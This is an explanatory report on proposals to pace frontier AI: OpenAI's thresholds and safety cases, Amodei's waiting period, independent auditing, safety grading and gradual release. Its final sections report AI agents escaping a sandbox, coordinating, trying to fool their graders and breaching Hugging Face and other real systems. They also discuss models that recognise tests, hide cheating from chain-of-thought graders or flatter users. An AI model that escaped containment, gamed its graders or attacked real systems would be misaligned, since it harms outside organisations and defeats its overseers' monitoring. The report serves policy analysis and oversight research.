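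People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the proposal describes perplexity as the closest available approximation to a model's IQ and, together with other evaluations, the most promising basis for thresholds. But perplexity compares models only with each other, just as IQ compares people with each other, and predicting the next token of OpenAI's code isn't a sensible test of human intelligence. Perplexity could therefore mark the points at which a company must demonstrate its safeguards, but it can't show how far a model is ahead of people.

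The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability. OpenAI's stated reason is that models are becoming harder to monitor as they improve, and Altman expects monitorability and alignment to be what limits progress in the near term. Another reason is that much of the evidence for other safeguards depends on monitorability. If a model behaves well in every test, its developers need to know whether it is well aligned or has recognised the tests. Pachocki expects that as perplexity falls, models will get better at recognising tests and today's methods of checking alignment will get worse.

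OpenAI also has a competitive reason to want common standards. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI complains of often having to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules. The company cites its September pause in training, which it says hurt it competitively. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. InfoCom notes that they leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

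### Safety cases for training runs

In September, OpenAI had already proposed conditions for a later stage of development, arguing that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called a safety case, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies write, an aspirational "north star" for this documentation. The guidelines concern only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they don't cover pretraining or deployment.

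The guidelines are based on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and a safety case would have to support a claim about each. OpenAI added conditions for deployment in November.

| Claim | Evidence or measures | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | AI agents and people check the training tasks; graders penalise exploits; a blocking threshold applies if the model recognises too many tests | Before the run continues |
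| The model can't escape | Copies of the model from earlier in the run attack the sandbox and surrounding network; testers attack every service the model could touch | Before the run continues, then repeatedly |
| People would notice misbehaviour and stop it | Live monitors watch the agents; alerts reach someone on call and automatically pause the run; nobody can alter the transcripts | Throughout the run |
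| The combined protections suit wider access | Results on alignment and monitorability, and controls on what the model can access | Before internal use, and again before release |

OpenAI's September deadline applies to all the documentation. The other times in the table depend on when each kind of evidence can be collected, since a monitor can be shown to work only during a run.

One guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so. If the grader lowers its score for the written plan, the model may learn to stop faking results, or it may learn to fake them without writing down the plan. Developers who rely on the chain of thought to catch cheating could then mistake the change for better behaviour.

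OpenAI also wants monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch nearly all harmful actions. Higher recall usually brings more false alarms. If agents in a training run took a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, a monitor that caught all ten but also flagged one harmless action in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Pausing the run for each alarm would nearly halt training, but staff who dismissed alarms quickly might dismiss the real ones too. A safety case should therefore report both a monitor's recall and its false-alarm rate.

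The procedure OpenAI described in November treats the early stages of development as the least certain. Because OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment during training, it trains frontier models without live internet access and isolates them from the underlying computers and the outside network. It monitors all internal use that involves tools. Alignment matters more once employees or customers give the model access to real systems. These conditions cover much of the period before release, but OpenAI doesn't appear to require a safety case before it starts pretraining, the stage that worries Pachocki most.

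Mowshowitz doesn't know whether OpenAI's version of safety cases would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put the company far ahead of current practice.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

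He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to solve today's alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now that models behave in these ways, he thinks even one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that time as better day-to-day operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

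In September Amodei proposed steps for companies, for democratic countries and for the world. At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
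2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A company could not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

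Under this plan the government could also block a training run, an internal deployment or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

The embedded evaluators are meant to provide a way to check the other promises. They would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to NDTV Profit, they could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

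Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to doing the same. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company fully provides employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. For example, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report on its research. Bank supervisors also handle confidential accounts, but they report to a regulator that can read them. An evaluator who cannot disclose the evidence to the public or a regulator can offer only a personal judgement.

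Mowshowitz also doubts that risk assessments would constrain an uncooperative company, because he can't see how to specify a report that such a company couldn't game. He still finds the existing reports valuable, and often embarrassing for the companies that wrote them.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters data or to speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and that successor would build the next. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do this. But it is hard to say where on the spectrum a law should intervene, because the same programming task can be routine or part of building a successor.

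Under the waiting period, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The rule avoids the need to classify each task by how much autonomy the AI has. With a 90-day wait, at most four models a year could each be used to improve the next. The maximum is six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. The rule would therefore matter most if AI research became much faster than it is now.

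At today's pace, waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because the company can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, then in a 75-day wait researchers using the old model would do what would take 50 days with the new one, so the company would lose 25 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the total effect with a model that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built to simulate AI development. Its median results are:

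| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These medians come from very wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also makes the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, rather than with the previous version.

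### Anthropic's trial and its delayed model

Anthropic has started to apply a short version of the rule to itself. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has approved the model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the period.

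The exemption makes sense, since the purpose of waiting is to give people time to study the model. But the boundary is unclear, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves its alignment and also makes it a better research assistant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may postpone it further. Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision. The company is moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before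 it uses significant algorithmic advances in training, it will also assess whether they make models harder to monitor.

Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the figure is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues in the meantime, and the model trained in January can benefit from what the staff have learned since November. But the estimate only measures how much the postponement slows AI. Anthropic's stated purpose was to finish security and alignment work before the new model existed, and whether the postponement achieves that depends on how much of the work Anthropic completes by January.

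Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original date, will see training begin, and decides when its preparations are good enough. The post adds that the company had already told prospective shareholders in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, so the November announcement was only partly new. The October disclosure makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could check the dates more directly and also see whether staff used the new model for prohibited work during its first 14 days.

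### The two companies' proposals compared

OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals answer the five questions of an operational definition quite differently.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Log-perplexity with other evaluations; monitorability for passing the first threshold | Capability thresholds, along with safety and security |
| Compared with whom | Other models for perplexity; people for the limit on superintelligence | Earlier frontier models for the waiting period |
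| Required level | No first limit yet | A wait of 60–90 days for a "significantly" more capable model |
| Who judges | Left open | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| What follows | No further development past the limit until companies meet the agreed milestone | A wait, or a block on training, internal use or release |

OpenAI's proposal is more specific about the measurement, while Anthropic's is more specific about the judges and the consequences. The two could be combined by having embedded evaluators run the perplexity tests and defining "significantly greater capabilities" as a drop in perplexity of a stated size. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, where they might agree on such details.

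The proposals also treat automated research differently. OpenAI opposes fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*), but Pachocki's limit would apply regardless of who or what did the research. His limit could stop people from using a pretraining breakthrough they made without AI, while Amodei's waiting period would not apply until they had trained the resulting model. The waiting period would slow down a company whose AI improved only post-training, but a perplexity limit would not.

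### The case against such limits

A condition on training requires evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet. A laboratory can test a finished model for weeks before releasing it, but before pretraining it can only extrapolate from smaller or older ones. If abilities emerge unpredictably, as Pachocki says they do, the extrapolation is least reliable where the condition matters most. Training in stages would help, because the laboratory could stop at intervals, test how well its monitors still work, and continue only if they pass. But it would have built part of the risky model before knowing whether it should, so it would need strong containment from the start.

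Lifland argues against using safety cases to set the pace of AI development, at least for now, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to state and measure, though someone would still have to decide which computations count as research, and more efficient methods would gradually weaken it.

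His colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the ideal rule in the longer run is a limit on risk. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a law that allows less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as assessed by third parties. A company that stayed just within that limit all year would impose a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Few people would accept that if they saw it as a yearly figure, and no current method could distinguish 1% from 0.1%. The example shows why Amodei and OpenAI prefer conditions that someone could check, even though these measure the danger only indirectly.

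Others think the proposals are far too weak. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research and negotiate an international agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The main disagreement is over whether AI can be built safely, because a 90-day wait just postpones the problem if a few months of extra work can't make the next model safe.

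Opponents in industry make the opposite complaint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that the regulator would become a single point of failure and that the largest laboratories would end up writing rules to keep out competitors. A rule that applies only to frontier models would spare most small companies, but it could make it expensive for them to catch up. It would also give established companies some influence over where the frontier officially begins.

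Competition is the most immediate obstacle. Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and possibly all of the lead over an American rival. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. A company can withstand one such delay, but if its rivals don't follow, each further delay means that more of the most advanced models will come from laboratories that have accepted no conditions.

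## Readiness of governments and society

A laboratory could meet every condition in its own safety policy and still release a model that society can't cope with. Hospitals may depend on software that nobody patches any more, and a government may employ no one who can check the laboratory's claims. Miles Brundage therefore includes governments and the public when he asks whether anyone is ready for AGI. OpenAI has argued that society prepares mainly by using one AI system after another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want society to become better at handling surprises, however AI develops.

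### Brundage's account of readiness

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote in his resignation post that no frontier laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

He defined readiness as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. This definition doesn't depend on anyone deciding when AGI has arrived. He considered "AGI" an overloaded term that encourages people to think in terms of before and after.

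He also separated being ready from being on track to be ready in time. A town that is halfway through building a flood wall isn't ready for a flood, but it may be on track if the floods come in spring. Being on track is much harder to judge because it depends on two uncertain dates. Suppose a government needs about 24 months to train inspectors and rehearse its emergency plans, and expects a dangerous model in about 30 months, which leaves a margin of about six months. If the first estimate has a standard deviation of 6 months and the second of 12, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the margin has a standard deviation of √(6² + 12²), or about 13 months. The government then has roughly a one-in-three chance of being late.

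Brundage named several factors that would decide whether companies and the world were on track: how the culture of safety and security develops inside companies, how regulation changes their incentives, how capable AI becomes, and how hard it is to make safe. He stressed culture because regulation determined so few of the laboratories' decisions. He asked Congress to provide adequate funding for the US AI Safety Institute and the agency that tracks exports of advanced chips. He also warned that treating AI as a race between democracies and autocracies would encourage both sides to cut corners.

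OpenAI broke up his team when he left. According to Fortune (2024), the team's job was to think about policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI. Its economic researchers moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. OpenAI had already disbanded its Superalignment team in May, a year after announcing it, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW. That team had worked on controlling AI much smarter than people.

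OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had asked whether the outside world could cope with what the company was building. Its work may continue after the team's breakup, and economists may have more influence under a chief economist than inside a small policy group. But product teams have little reason to ask whether the world is ready, especially if the answer might delay their products. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on frontier policy in the team, left soon after the breakup because she thought she could pursue the mission more effectively elsewhere.

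### Independent auditing

Brundage's main proposal since then is for independent evidence about AI companies' work. He co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its guiding idea is that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to evaluate themselves.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that publishing more information won't be enough, because some details must stay secret to avoid helping thieves or competitors, and others mean little to non-experts. Financial auditors deal with the same problem by examining confidential records and publishing a conclusion. AI auditors would do the same, checking a company's claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information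 security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. In an April interview on *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this shift from individual models to the organisations that build them.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much they prove. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the laboratory tells them. At the highest, they could rule out deception on any substantive matter. Suppose a laboratory claims that nobody has used its new model for a prohibited kind of research. In a weak audit, the auditors might accept a summary from the laboratory. In a stronger one, they would read the usage logs, and in the strongest, they would also have to establish that the logs were complete and unaltered.

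They recommend AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, for every frontier developer, and AAL-2 soon for the companies furthest ahead. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so for now the plan can't protect against a company determined to mislead its auditors. It could still catch exaggeration, carelessness and wishful thinking, which are probably more common.

An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes its model, so each conclusion would list its assumptions and expire when one no longer holds. A more familiar problem is that payment can bias auditors. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI with the power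 to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

AVERI has to protect its own independence too. The donors Brundage lists in *The Launch of AVERI* include an insurance business, which would presumably gain if audits became common, and current and former employees of frontier companies, but no executives. No donor provides most of the money. Few organisations do this work. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes independent AI auditing as only beginning to emerge.

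### Turning the definition into a grid

Brundage's definition contains three activities and three standards, which makes nine combinations. Each needs an indicator that an outsider could observe. The indicators below are illustrations and do not come from Brundage.

| | Safely | Securely | Beneficially |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Develop** | Staff have practised halting a training run while outsiders watched | A hired team has tried to steal the model's weights and failed | The laboratory spends a published share of its computing power on problems with little commercial return, such as neglected diseases |
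| **Deploy** | Hospitals and banks that rely on a model have practised working without it | Operators of essential services fix serious software flaws within days | Independent studies find better results for the public, such as shorter waits for treatment |
| **Govern** | Ministries and laboratories have rehearsed a plan for a serious AI incident and fixed what went wrong | The government has enough technical staff to check a laboratory's security for itself | The government has a funded plan for people who lose their jobs, and has announced what would set it off |

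The laboratory controls most of the top row but little of the other two rows. It can't make a hospital replace its old computers or a ministry hire engineers, but it can delay releasing a model until they have had time to do so.

Some of these goals also conflict. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking abilities made the release more secure but blocked some legitimate defensive work. Giving more inspectors access to a model's weights would help a government check safety claims, but it would also increase the number of people and computers the weights could be stolen from. An average across the nine cells would hide such conflicts.

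Protecting the weights matters more than most of the other entries, because a thief who copied them could remove the developer's other safeguards. It is also among the hardest to observe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists weight security as one of their shared elements. These policies describe what the companies intend to do, but don't establish that a thief would fail. The hired team in the grid would provide better evidence, though its failure would show only that this team didn't get in with the budget and time it had.

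A government would need to reassess every cell whenever models became much faster or more skilled, because Brundage's definition refers to "increasingly capable" systems. For example, an emergency plan that assumes officials have a week to respond is useless against an attack that spreads in an hour.

### How reviewers grade companies' plans

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to compare how companies are preparing. The institute is a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. One area, "existential safety", covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

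| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported similarly poor grades in the previous edition. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". One called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the plan's reliance on studying the inside of models, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

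Only one of the grade's four indicators concerns strategy; the others cover monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, and support for outside researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. A company could therefore earn a D+ without a credible plan for AGI, and according to the reviewers, three companies more or less did so.

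The overall grades are even less informative about AGI, because existential safety counts for only a sixth of the total. With a zero in that area, Anthropic would still have scored about 2.4 overall and received a C+.

Reviewers set their own weights for the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential. Not every reviewer graded every area. If four reviewers graded an area, one of them changing a D to a C would raise the average by 0.25, most of the distance between neighbouring grades. Small differences, such as the one between OpenAI's D+ and Google DeepMind's D, therefore mean little, but the gap between those two companies and the six that failed is harder to dismiss.

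The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on public evidence and has to assume that official reports are true. It acknowledges that it can't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. It doesn't grade how companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough about it. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that five companies answered the Institute's survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

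The institute also has its own views. Its indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reject that call for honest reasons. The panel includes some of the field's most prominent voices on existential risk, and reviewers who considered that risk remote would probably have graded more generously.

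Evidence collection ended on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face, the pauses in training that followed, or the proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI made in the autumn. The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its latest in early December. The autumn proposals might raise the grades for strategy, but there is reason for caution because the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

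### The case for gradual release

The index treats readiness as something a company should plan. OpenAI has long argued that planning has limits and that people have to learn from using real systems. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules. A gradual transition also lets the public decide what it wants from AI while mistakes still do fairly little harm. Developers learn too, because they can't foresee everything that millions of users will try.

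In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger and larger versions over nine months, and by the end had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that this caution suited a world in which AGI arrives in one jump. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each system how to make the next one safe.

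OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) adds an economic argument about a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. Typical power users of ChatGPT use seven times as much computing power as typical users, and OpenAI wants to narrow the gap through wider access and tools that people can adapt. But heavy use is a poor measure of readiness, because heavy users may have learned when to distrust a chatbot or may have stopped checking its answers.

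OpenAI's argument depends on the steps being small. Frequent releases don't guarantee small steps, because two models released three months apart can differ enormously. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects pretraining to keep producing abilities that nobody predicted. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits.

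### Resilience instead of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also expect society to adapt step by step, but they rely less on the companies. They argue that AI will spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to respond.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. A government that restricts AI because it expects superintelligence may do great damage if the forecast is wrong, and one that relaxes because it expects slow progress may be caught unprepared. They therefore favour improving resilience, which is society's ability to deal with unforeseen developments. Their proposals include technical expertise in government, incident reporting, whistleblower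 protection, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

They would put many defences outside the model. The text of a persuasive email may be identical whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster, so a model writing one can't distinguish between them. But the email provider can see that the message went to 50,000 strangers from a new address. The provider's filters also work against fraudsters who use a different model or none.

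This argument is strong for fraud, and for hacking if defenders can fix flaws as fast as attackers find them. It is weaker where defence is much slower than attack. A new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even in an emergency, while an infection can cross the world in days. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because each company would become a single point of failure. They admit that some of their measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one were possible, so a government can't treat these measures as safe under every forecast.

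Auditing fits both views. Brundage argues that it makes sense even if AI is a normal technology, since whole industries grew up to make electrical goods and online payments safe. If AI is more dangerous than those, he thinks it is absurd to scrutinize it less. He and the Princeton researchers disagree about timing. He worries that the gaps will still be open when very capable systems arrive, while they expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

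### When society can learn from use

Learning from use requires someone to notice a harm, trace it to the AI system and correct it. If a fault does h units of harm a day, takes d days to notice and r days to fix, the total harm is roughly h × (d + r). Gradual release works well when h, d and r are all small.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came close to this ideal. The model began to flatter users and endorse plainly bad ideas. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company's other tests looked good and it released the update anyway. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Public use exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and since the model ran on OpenAI's computers, the company could replace it for everyone. It couldn't have done that with a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

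Some harms take much longer to recognise. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots from leading companies encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later died by suicide. Developers may learn from these cases, but the deaths cannot be reversed, and courts may take years to establish what part the chatbots played. Effects on education or employment could take even longer to recognise. If an effect takes two years to appear in statistics and a company releases a major model every four months, the company will by then have released five more models since the one that caused the effect, and a sixth will be due.

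When a harm is sudden, most of the damage happens before anyone can respond, so shortening d and r hardly helps. According to the institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. If a company released such a model to everyone at once, attackers could use it on the first day, while defenders would still have to write, test and install fixes. The world would learn a great deal, but the harm would be severe.

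Companies and governments have responded with another kind of gradual release, in which more users get access over time. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July. This gives defenders a head start. But the trusted partners are probably large organisations with good security staff, so a preview provides little evidence of how a small hospital or a town council will manage.

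The public learns least from models that never leave the company, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and no other company disclosed even that much. Stricter rules on release create a dilemma because they put the public's experience further behind what laboratories are using.

History gives little reason to expect that institutions will catch up by themselves. Brundage asked several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny various technologies had received over time. In most cases, scrutiny had either jumped after an accident that killed many people or risen slowly over decades. He warns readers not to take the details seriously, and scores produced this way are weak evidence, but the pattern matches the history of aviation and medicines. If very capable AI arrives within a few years,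 waiting for a disaster would be a poor plan, and there would not be time for decades of slow improvement.

Auditors with access to unreleased models could supply some of the missing experience, if they can warn the people who need to act. Resilience also helps, because some defences work without any knowledge of the model. A hospital that can run for a week without its network is better prepared for an escaped agent, an ordinary criminal gang or a botched software update, and nobody has to predict which will come first. But it has to buy the equipment and train its staff beforehand, and a few weeks' notice of a new model won't be enough time to do that.

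## Can a laboratory show that its safeguards are sufficient?

Safety policies, limits on training and independent audits all depend on someone being able to tell whether a laboratory's safeguards work. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that safeguards they relied on had already failed. Both failures happened during tests of hacking ability, which laboratories run partly to find out what safeguards a model needs.

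### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers that it had "tested and validated", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It gave the agents no internet access and expected each to work alone. OpenAI already monitored the chains of thought of many models in training, but it did not run those monitors on these tests.

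The agents bypassed the restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many were stuck on unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded private code and broke into OpenAI's research systems.

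Hugging Face detected the attack first. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and the security team repaired the damage and let testing resume. The people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

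OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and set clearer rules about who can stop a run. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the breach to improve the monitors it used in its investigation. If the monitors now in use benefited from that work, their success on this incident is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

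### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model got into the real systems of one of three outside organisations. The test environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that supplied it. Anthropic had believed there was no access and had told the models so.

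The models at first treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company database containing several hundred rows of real data, and continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

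Anthropic found all three cases within two days of starting to look. But the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations it reached first hadn't noticed anything. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

Spot checks would probably have missed them too. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, it would have needed to read about 55,000.

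Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It also moved 150 product engineers mainly to security work and planned new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately misconfigured test with no permitted solution. A separate case is also evidence against blaming only the faulty setup. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access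 (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

A safeguard can also pass every test but not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic needed to check where the filters were switched on, because better tests of the filters would not have revealed the gap.

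### What 300 clean trials can show

Until late July, Anthropic knew of no test in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems, but it hadn't looked closely enough for this to be much evidence that none had occurred. Failing to find a danger is evidence that it is absent only to the extent that the search would have found it.

Statistics can put a number on this in the simplest case. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials can't rule out at 95% confidence:

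p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

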